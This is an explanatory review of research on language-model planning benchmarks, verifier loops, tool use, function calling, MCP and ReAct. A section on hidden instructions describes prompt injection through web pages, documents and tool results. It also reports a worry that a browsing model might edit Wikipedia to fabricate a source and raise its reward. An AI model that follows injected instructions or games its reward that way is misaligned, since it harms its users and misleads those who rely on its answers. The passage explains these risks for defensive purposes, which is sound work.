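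Feedback also sometimes let the model change plans in ways that the prompt's examples did not show. When the robot failed to lift a purple block and a person said it was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one. However, wrong feedback caused new errors. A false report of failure led to pointless retries, and a false report of success left the planner with wrong information about the table. Even with accurate feedback, the model sometimes chose an object that was not there.

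### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Household tasks are a weak test of planning. Many have only one goal, a robot can usually undo a mistake, and a model's training text describes most of them many times. A model may therefore produce a good plan for making breakfast largely from recall. A group at Arizona State University led by Subbarao Kambhampati wanted problems where familiar routines would not be enough. Their benchmark, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), uses the kind of problem that planning researchers have studied for decades.

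A classical planning problem consists of a set of facts true at the start, a set of facts that must be true at the end, and a list of actions. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), facts that it makes true, add(*a*), and facts that it makes false, del(*a*). An agent may take the action in state *s* only if every precondition is true in *s*. The next state is then

*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

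To put down a block, for example, the hand must be holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand is empty. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal facts are true at the end. Researchers write such problems in a formal language called PDDL, and a program called VAL can check any proposed plan, so no human has to judge whether it seems reasonable.

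PlanBench's main test is Blocksworld, in which one hand stacks coloured blocks. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one and a yellow block sits on an orange one. The goal is to have orange on red. The hand cannot pick up the orange block while the yellow one is on it, so the shortest plan is to unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on red. GPT-4 first moved the red block to the table, so its plan took six steps instead of four. VAL accepted the longer plan because it was valid.

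Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the same problems by replacing the familiar words:

| Blocksworld | Disguised version |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Put down a block | Succumb an object |
| Stack a block on another | Overcome an object from another |
| Unstack a block from another | Feast an object from another |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Block *a* is on block *b* | Object *a* craves object *b* |

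The prompt still states every rule, including which facts must be true before an "attack" and which facts the attack changes. The two versions are identical to a conventional planning program, which uses the rules and ignores what the names mean in English.

GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the 600 ordinary problems, which had three to five blocks. It solved 4.3% with the misleading names and 2% with random strings instead. InstructGPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 6.8% of the ordinary problems. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching patterns, since real reasoning about the rules should not depend on the names.

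The lower score alone does not prove this, because meaningful names could also help a system that does reason keep track of the facts. But such a system should still solve many problems with only a few blocks, and GPT-4 solved almost none. Planning also requires predicting the results of actions. Given a state and a series of permitted actions, GPT-4 described the resulting state correctly only 31.8% of the time, even with the ordinary names.

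### The case for an external verifier

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model retrieves something close to a plan from its training text and cannot reliably work out a new one. Part of their argument is that a model spends the same amount of time on each token however hard the problem is, whereas planning can require a long search.

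Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguished knowing about plans from assembling one that works. A model can list what a wedding involves, and the list will look like a plan to someone who doesn't have to carry it out. But a working plan must also settle conflicts between its steps, such as two events that need the same room. They thought many reports of successful planning had missed this distinction or had used settings where steps rarely conflict. They also found that ReAct-style prompts helped little on their own planning problems. SayCan fits their view because it filters the language model's suggestions through a separate estimate of what will work.

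Asking a model to check and correct its own plan may not improve it. Kambhampati's group tested self-correction with graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

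Their alternative, called LLM-Modulo, gives the checking to other software:

1. The language model proposes a complete plan.
2. One or more external checkers test it. For a problem in PDDL, the checker can be VAL.
3. If the plan fails, a controller turns the errors into a new prompt. This may say only that the plan is wrong, or it may list every fault.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the cycle continues until the checkers accept one or the attempts run out.

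The combined system is sound, meaning it never returns an invalid plan as long as the checker's rules are right. It may not be complete, meaning it may not find a plan whenever one exists, because the model may never propose a valid one. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success rose to 82% on Blocksworld and reached 70% on a package-delivery problem. It reached only about 10% on the disguised blocks, since checking cannot help much when nearly all the proposals are bad.

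The approach also needs a checker, and somebody has to write its rules. This is easy for block-stacking problems but hard for most everyday requests. Programming is an exception, because software can run the code and test it. Kambhampati and colleagues noted that automated programming had already settled on this kind of loop.

### Reasoning models

The argument about fixed computation applies to a single token, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens on a harder problem. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model designed to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested it on PlanBench in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. With the misleading names it solved 52.8%, while no earlier model had reached 5%. With random strings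 it solved 37.3%.

Kambhampati's group accepted that this was a new kind of result, and described o1 as an approximate reasoner instead of an approximate retriever. But in their tests, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, even with ordinary names. It solved 12.7% of problems in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one bad push can make the goal unreachable.

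The model also rarely identified impossible problems. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 small block problems impossible by adding a contradictory condition to each goal. The model correctly called 27% of them unsolvable. It gave a full plan for 54% and an empty plan for the rest. With random names, it also wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

The conventional planner Fast Downward solved every problem in PlanBench's block and delivery sets, in about 0.12 seconds each on a personal computer. The o1 model took about 40 seconds for an ordinary block problem. Running o1 on a hundred problems cost about $42, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

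Adding an external verifier helped o1 more than it had helped earlier models. Success rose from 23.6% to 98.2% within seven rounds on the 110 large block problems, and from 12.7% to 43.6% on Sokoban. These results support part of each side's case, because the model could propose plans good enough for the loop to succeed but was often wrong without the verifier.

### Competition problems

PlanBench's small problems soon became too easy to distinguish strong models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, where researchers compare planning programs. They generated 45 new problems of each kind so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some had plans of more than 1,000 steps.

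The language models received the rules and the problem in PDDL and had to write the whole plan without tools. VAL checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. The results below include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that Corrêa and colleagues added in a 2026 revision.

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
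| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini solved only 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu overall, but the results differed widely between kinds of problem. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 problems about preparing sandwiches for children, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On problems about planning planetary rovers' work, Scorpion Maidu solved 31 and Gemini solved 16. The language models did best on problems where the plan repeats a similar pattern of actions many times.

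Using random names tests the old explanation that models only retrieve plans. Gemini solved just 14 fewer problems with them. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, for example identifying Sokoban from the rules for pushing objects on a grid. Knowledge from training may have helped with those. But it never identified the other four kinds, and the number of those it solved fell by only seven, from 141 to 134. That result is hard to explain as recall of familiar plans.

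Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a system could find a valid plan, and they write that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. That advantage is limited on large problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) used Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan length can be calculated with a formula. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes did not solve any of them within 60 seconds.

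### What remains in dispute

The best language models now find valid plans for clearly specified problems about as well as the best specialised programs, though they use far more computing. The claim that language models cannot plan therefore no longer fits the evidence, at least for problems of this kind. Kambhampati's point about guarantees still stands, because a language model can return an invalid plan with no sign that anything is wrong. A verifier therefore remains useful whenever somebody can build one.

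Tests of narrower skills give a less favourable picture. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) tests parts of planning separately, such as identifying which actions are possible in a given state. With few exceptions, the models scored below 65%, including reasoning models. These scores conflict less with the competition results than they may seem to, because a model can write a valid plan by finding one suitable action at each step, without being able to list every action available.

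Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the 1,040 questions in this benchmark to ask whether planning is a single ability. They tested eleven open models and fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best fit had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gave each question a difficulty on both, *b*₁ and *b*₂:

*p*(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

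The function σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. One ability is judging whether a single action is possible and what it changes. It improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The other is judging the problem as a whole, such as whether any series of actions can reach a given state, and it hardly improved. Letting the models keep notes in files as they searched did not generally help either.

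The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems, but it suggests why o1 had trouble with impossible problems. A model needs to find only one plan to show that a goal is reachable, but it has to rule out every plan to show that a goal is unreachable.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tests agents on planning tasks written in ordinary language. Each task has a hidden PDDL version for checking, and some tasks have no solution. When the agent had to write its whole plan in advance, the best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks. The choice of model affected success more than the choice of prompting strategy or agent design.

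An agent with a computer terminal can write a problem in PDDL, run a planner such as Fast Downward and read the answer, instead of relying on the model's own planning. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that even ordinary language models are usually good at translating problems into PDDL, and that combining one with a planner costs a fraction of what a reasoning model does. The agent still needs a correct description of the problem and a way to call the planner.

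## Giving language models tools and a browser

A planner such as Fast Downward is one of many tools that a language model can use. A tool here is any program, such as a calculator, a search engine or a company's database, that takes input written by the model and returns a result as text. Tools can supply information that a model lacks, such as today's exchange rate, and do long sums, which the models of 2022 often got wrong. But the model still has to recognise when it needs a tool, pick the right one and write a correct input.

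### WebGPT's browser

WebGPT, OpenAI's browsing version of GPT-3, answered questions that need a paragraph. Most of them came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues limited the model's text browser to a short list of commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page |
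| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of a phrase |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End: answer | Stops browsing and starts writing |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without answering |

The model stopped browsing when it gave an end command or reached a limit on its actions or on the total length of its quotes. It then received the question and the saved quotes, and wrote an answer that cited them. The quotes also let the people who judged the answers compare a claim with its source instead of researching it themselves.

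The best version of WebGPT came out of three stages:

1. **Imitation.** GPT-3 learned to predict the commands that people had issued in recorded demonstrations.
2. **A reward model.** People compared pairs of answers to the same question, about 21,500 pairs in all. From most of these, another network learned to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)). A lead of one point means a preference of about 73%.
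3. **Best of several.** The imitation-trained model attempted each question 64 times, and the system returned the answer with the highest score.

Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. People preferred the answers from this model to those of the imitation-only model 58% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 answers instead raised the figure to 68%, and combining the two methods added little. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and evaluate afterwards which visits were useful. However, it must make all 64 attempts for every question, while reinforcement learning uses most of its computation during training.

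People preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counting as half. The first figure is better evidence because the model and the demonstrators had used the same browser and cited sources, whereas many of the Reddit questions had attracted only a few low-effort answers. A model that merely copied its demonstrators would not be expected to pass 50%, so the human comparisons used in training probably improved the model beyond what the demonstrations alone could.

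WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. This was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The model sometimes quoted very unreliable websites, and a citation can make a false answer more convincing. Nakano and colleagues also warned that their training rewarded references that judges found persuasive, even if these gave a one-sided picture of the evidence.

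### MRKL: sending the question to a module

WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations to learn one tool. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) proposed a design that lets developers add tools one at a time. MRKL stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. A fairly small neural network called the router sends each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or a specialised language model. If no module fits, a general language model answers. To add a module, developers retrain only the router.

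The router also has to turn the question into an input that the module accepts. For a calculator, it has to turn "How much is fifty-eight plus twelve?" into `58 + 12`. Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs tested this step with a language model of 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 40 single-digit additions and tested it on numbers of up to nine digits.

| Digits in each number | Model with calculator | GPT-3 without calculator |
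|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 100% | not reported |

Longer numbers made no difference, as one would expect when the model only had to copy them and name the operation. Changes in wording were harder. After training on numbers written as digits, the system correctly answered only 15.6% of questions with the numbers spelled out. After training on spelled-out numbers, it answered questions written in digits with 98.7% accuracy.

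Every error in these experiments came from passing the wrong numbers or operations to the calculator. After training on single operations, the system correctly answered about 1% of questions like "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" The answer is 34, but if the model sends the calculator (2 + 4) × 8, the calculator returns 48. More varied training helped. When Karpas and colleagues trained the model on about half of 29 kinds of two-operation problem and tested it on the rest, average accuracy was above 90% for 22 of the kinds. They concluded that developers would have to train and test the extraction of inputs separately for each module. The experiment did not test how well the router chose between modules.

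### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a language model produce most of its own training data. Human examples are expensive, and a tool call that looks useful to a person may not help a model. They used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. The method has four steps:

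1. A prompt with a few examples gets GPT-J to insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text.
2. Software runs each call and records the result.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the next words of the text easier to predict.
4. GPT-J trains on the same text with the surviving calls and results inserted.

The filter uses the model's prediction loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. For a call at position *i* in a text *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the loss is

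*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*ⱼ₋ᵢ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁), summed from *j* = *i* to *n*

Here *z* is extra text placed in front of the passage. The weights *w* are 1/3 for the first token after the call, then 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, and zero for all later tokens. The result therefore has to help almost immediately. The filter compares two losses:

*L*⁺ = *L*(call and result)

*L*⁻ = min(*L*(nothing), *L*(call without result))

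It keeps the call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a margin the researchers set. *L*⁻ includes the loss for a call without its result because the question alone can hint at the next words, and the filter should measure only how much the answer helps.

One text in the training data gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the number, GPT-J inserted a call asking for the river's length, and the question-answering system returned "6,853 km". Suppose, for simplicity, that the number is a single token and the result changes no other probability. If the model gives the number a probability of 0.002 without the result and 0.9 with it, the loss falls by 1/3 × ln(0.9/0.002), or about 2.04. These probabilities are invented, but the actual score was close, at 2.08. Schick and colleagues list scores for other calls too:

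| Call | Result | What the text says next | *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the length of the Nile | 6,853 km | 6,853 kilometres | 2.08 |
| Calculate 735 / 499 | 1.47 | 1.47 times hotter | 1.59 |
| Search for "Fast train success" | A passage about a hit single | An advertisement continues | 0.92 |
| Calculate 85 / 23 | 3.70 | 65% had a heart condition | −0.02 |

A margin of 1.0 keeps only the first two calls, while a margin of 0.5 would also keep the irrelevant search. Schick and colleagues chose a margin for each tool, and suggested that a little noise in the kept calls might be useful because it teaches the model not to rely on every result.

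When the trained model writes a tool call, the software pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets it continue. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tests, with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Mathematical word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
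| General questions (WebQuestions) | 18.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Questions about dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

The scores with tools off show that most of the gain came from the tools, not the extra training. With tools, the model beat one about 25 times its size on three of these tests. However, Toolformer called the question-answering system for 98.1% of the T-REx facts, and that system was itself a language model, so the gain on T-REx came partly from another model's knowledge. On WebQuestions, Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search, but it could not reword a poor query or browse through several results.

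Toolformer was also worse at deciding when to call a tool than these scores suggest. The software started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Under this rule, the model called a tool for every question in WebQuestions, including those it could have answered alone. When the opening token had to be the single most likely one, the model called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions and scored 19.3%, barely more than without tools. Those calls tended to go to questions it would otherwise have answered badly. The training also took no account of how much computation a call requires.

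Toolformer's training method could not teach sequences of tool calls, because GPT-J generated each call in the training data independently. A question about which team a footballer plays for now might require checking the calendar and then searching with the date. The tests also allowed Toolformer only one call per question.

### Function calling

Meanwhile, ReAct had used a prompt to give a model a few actions for searching Wikipedia. Formats set only by a prompt were fragile. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that the company had trained to recognise when a question needs a function and to reply with the function's inputs in JSON, a standard notation for structured data.

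One of OpenAI's examples is a question about the weather in Boston. The exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer describes a function, `get_current_weather`, which takes a location and a unit, either Celsius or Fahrenheit.
2. The user asks what the weather is like in Boston.
3. The model returns the function's name and the inputs `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}`.
4. The developer's software runs the function and adds the result to the context.
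5. The model answers the user or calls another function.

The developer's software still decides whether to run the function. A well-formed call can contain the wrong values. If the user meant the Boston in Lincolnshire, the call above may return the weather for Boston, Massachusetts.

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from prompting to training as a trade-off. A prompt can introduce a new tool immediately, but it adds tokens to every request and often becomes unreliable on long tasks. Training makes tool use faster and more reliable, but requires large amounts of good data. The two methods also work together, since a model trained for function calling still relies on a description of each new function in its context.

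### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling gave developers a common way to get inputs from a model, but each application still needed its own connection to each service. Connecting ten applications to twenty services could require 200 connectors. If they all follow one standard, each application and each service only has to implement it once, for a total of 30 implementations.

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) proposed such a standard, usually called MCP. A service such as Google Drive or GitHub offers its tools through a program called a server, and an AI application connects through a client. The client can request a list of the server's tools and put their descriptions in the model's context. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and inputs, for example `search` and `{"q": "otters"}`. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide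 to Agentic AI* (2026), MCP describes inputs in the same format as OpenAI's function calling, so developers can reuse most of their existing tools.

Anthropic no longer runs the standard alone. In December 2025, the standard became a project of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). Until a large revision in July 2026, a server could keep a session for each client, so a client's requests had to reach the same machine or several machines had to share the session records. Now every request contains the information needed to process it.

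A tool that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can return an identifier, which the model includes in its next call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another.

By July 2026, MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The number of developers is far smaller, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 MCP servers.

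### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

Each new connection also brings in text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. A model receives the user's request and a tool's results as tokens in the same context, and it may follow an instruction that somebody has placed in a web page, document or email. This is called prompt injection. OpenAI warned about this risk when it released function calling, citing a demonstration in which untrusted data from a tool led a model to take unintended actions.

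The damage an agent can cause depends on what it can do. WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, so a misleading page could spoil its answer but do little else. Nakano and colleagues saw a risk in giving such a model more freedom, even without a hostile page. A model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and reinforcement learning would encourage this if it raised the reward.

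OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have agents ask the user before sending an email, posting online or buying something. The 2026 version of MCP makes this confirmation easier to build in. A server can reply that it needs confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer. The revision also tightened the rules for checking who may connect to a server. These checks protect accounts, but an authorised server can still return a document containing a hidden instruction.

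### Learning from the result

Toolformer learned from isolated calls, and early work on function calling mainly aimed to get a single call right. An agent that fixes a bug may make dozens of calls, and one that looks reasonable may prove useless. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks, rewarding them for the outcome. Hu and colleagues cite ReTool, which used this method to reduce needless calls by teaching a model when its own knowledge was enough.

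In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three kinds of task: fixing real bugs using only a computer terminal, answering hard questions by searching the web, and working with simulated shops, banks and other services. The simulated services came from *Agent World Model* (2026), a collection of 1,000 artificial environments. All the tools were available through MCP, so the same training software worked for each kind of task.

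For every task, the model made eight attempts, each in its own copy of the environment if it could change anything there. An attempt earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. For bugs, success meant passing hidden tests. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the other attempts at the same task:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempts get *A* = 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training makes the model's choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from that task.

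| Task | Success at start | Success at end | Average response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 11% | 43% | 13,000 → 33,000 |
| Web research | 22% | 52% | under 3,000 → about 40,000 |
| Simulated services | 48% | 55% | 1,000 → over 5,000 |

The model improved partly by investigating for longer, which uses more compute per attempt. These success rates were measured during training rather than in a separate test, so they do not show how well the skills carry over to other tasks.

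Results on separate tests vary widely. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning on four small models, whose scores on the multi-step part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) rose by 10.2, 3.7, 0.9 and 0.1 percentage points. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) trained a model first on examples of successful tool use and then on preferences between alternative decisions. The examples raised its BFCL score from 30.4 to 60.6, and the preferences added another 2.2 points. Most of a large improvement can therefore come from good examples, at least in a model that starts with a low score.

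In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple investigated which examples are worth generating. They used a language model to write 64 simulated apps, with 10,472 functions in total, and then 458,752 tasks. Each task had an instruction, a starting database, a sample solution and a program to check the result. They kept a task only if the checker rejected the starting database and accepted the database after the sample solution had run.

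A strong model, GLM-5.2, then attempted the tasks, and Szot and colleagues trained 849 versions of smaller models, in four sizes, to imitate its successful runs. They chose imitation because reinforcement learning for every version would have taken too much compute. The versions differed in how many apps, tasks per app and databases per task they had trained on.

Adding more tasks worked well with small amounts of data, but with larger amounts, adding new apps or repeating existing tasks with different databases worked better. Szot and colleagues fitted a formula to the smaller training runs and used it to predict the results of the largest quarter. Its average error on a normalised score was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the number of tasks.

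Models trained on the best mixture beat models trained on a large earlier dataset from NVIDIA by an average of 30.5 percentage points across three separate benchmarks. One of these, AppWorld, has tasks that involve several apps at once, although every training task used only one. The models had learned to list the available apps, look up an app's tools and read the documentation for the ones they needed, and they could do the same with apps they had never seen. Their context did not include descriptions of all the tools at the start.

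## Interleaving reasoning with action: ReAct

WebGPT issued browser commands without writing out any reasoning between them, while models prompted for a chain of thought wrote out their reasoning but could not look anything up. In October 2022 Yao and colleagues combined reasoning and action in ReAct, a prompting method in which a language model writes thoughts between its actions. Researchers still disagree about how much the thoughts contribute, and it seems to depend on the model and the task.

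### Thoughts as actions

An agent normally chooses from its environment's action space, *A*, which ReAct enlarges:

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

*L* is the space of language, meaning anything the model could write. A choice from *L* is a thought. The environment does not react to a thought and returns no observation, so only the context changes:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ)

Here *â*ₜ is the thought, which can still change what the model does next. If the context ends with a note that the knife needs washing, the model is more likely to output a command to go to the sink.

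*L* is unlimited, so an agent starting from scratch would be unlikely to find useful thoughts by trial and error. Yao and colleagues relied on what the 540-billion-parameter PaLM had already learned from text. They solved a few tasks by hand, typed their thoughts next to their actions, and put these records in the prompt as examples. In their thoughts, they split a goal into steps, recalled where people keep household objects, picked out the useful part of an observation, tracked progress, or changed a plan that had failed.

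For factual questions, the examples had a thought before every action. Household and shopping tasks can take dozens of actions, so their examples had thoughts only at important points, and the model chose when to write one.

### Two trajectories

The question-answering agent had three actions. It could search for a Wikipedia page and read its first five sentences, look up the next sentence on that page containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer. One hand-written example in the prompt is about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The task is to find the elevation of the area its eastern sector extends into.

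| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | A definition that does not mention the eastern sector |
| The eastern sector is still missing | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| Now find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | The name can mean two different regions |
| The one in the United States is needed | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
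| This answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

The agent has no reason to search for the High Plains until it receives the second observation. PaLM produced similar runs itself. In one, it had to name the president under whom an American admiral had served as ambassador to Britain, with the admiral identified only as a collaborator of the author David Chanoff. The model searched for Chanoff, then for Admiral William J. Crowe, and answered Bill Clinton.

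In a second run, from the household text game ALFWorld, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. PaLM first wrote a thought dividing the task into finding a knife, cleaning it and putting it down. In its next thought, it listed almost every piece of furniture as a likely place for the knife and proposed starting with the first cabinet. It found the knife at the eleventh place it visited. It then took the knife to the sink, cleaned it and put it on a countertop, writing a short thought before each new stage.

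When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the examples, the same model found the knife in the second place it looked. It then tried to clean the knife at a countertop, and the game returned "Nothing happens." The model repeated the same few commands until the run ended, without ever going to the sink. In this game, the thoughts helped the model keep track of what it had done and what came next, but they did not help with the search.

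### Results in the house and the shop

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM on 134 ALFWorld games in unfamiliar rooms and on 500 requests in WebShop, the simulated online shop. Each ALFWorld prompt contained two solved examples of the task type being tested, and each WebShop prompt contained one example.

| Agent | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | WebShop average reward × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71% | 40.0% | 66.6 |
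| Same examples without thoughts | 45% | 30.1% | 62.3 |
| Imitation learning | 37% | 29.1% | 59.9 |
| Human experts | not reported | 59.6% | 82.1 |

The ALFWorld figures are each method's best result. Yao and colleagues tested six versions of the prompt with different examples, and ReAct averaged 57% across them. Its lowest score, 48%, was still higher than the best score from a prompt without thoughts. GPT-3 scored 78.4%, higher than PaLM, even though the prompts were chosen for PaLM.

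The benefit of thoughts varied by household task. In the best runs, they raised the success rate from 74% to 96% for heating an object and from 42% to 58% for cleaning one. They made little difference for moving one object (88% without thoughts, 92% with them) and none for moving two (41% in both cases).

In WebShop, one customer wanted a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. Without thoughts, the model bought the first result, a box of strawberry-banana crisps for $85, and earned a reward of 0.125. With thoughts, it compared three results, rejected two, selected the right flavour and pack size, and earned the full reward. However, the thought just before the purchase named a pack of six, although the model then correctly selected the pack of sixteen. A written thought is therefore not always a reliable account of why the model acts as it does.

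Yao and colleagues also tested which kinds of thought mattered. They rewrote the examples so that the thoughts only restated the goal and the current step, imitating the Inner Monologue robot system. With these examples, the model scored 53% at best, compared with 71% for ReAct. In the knife game, it wrote that it needed "a clean knife", picked up a dirty one and put it on the counter without washing it. It then kept trying to put down a knife it no longer held. Across all the cleaning tasks, however, the restricted version did better than ReAct, 68% to 58%.

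### Results on factual questions

Results on the two factual tests were less clear. The task in FEVER is to determine whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information to settle it. HotpotQA's questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
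| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority of 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct first, then majority | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than chain of thought on FEVER but 2 points lower on HotpotQA. On both tests, it scored about 2 points higher than the version without thoughts, a much smaller gain than in ALFWorld. Searching helps on FEVER because a false claim may differ from the truth by a single detail. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. The model accepted this using chain of thought, but with ReAct it looked the film up and found that the release year was 2007.

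To find out why the methods failed, Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA runs, made up of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method. They classified the wrong answers as follows:

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck in a loop | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | does not apply |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
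| Right answer that did not match the stored wording | 29% | 28% |

Both methods got roughly 70% of questions wrong, so these shares are comparable. Access to Wikipedia removed the most common cause of failure, but faulty reasoning and failed searches replaced it. ReAct often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. It also depended on a deliberately weak search tool that could find little unless the model knew the exact page title.

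The zero rate applies only to wrong answers. Among ReAct's right answers, 6% involved invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for chain of thought. When asked whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first, the model read about the San Marco district of Venice, treated *About Time* as a 2013 film, and still gave the right answer.

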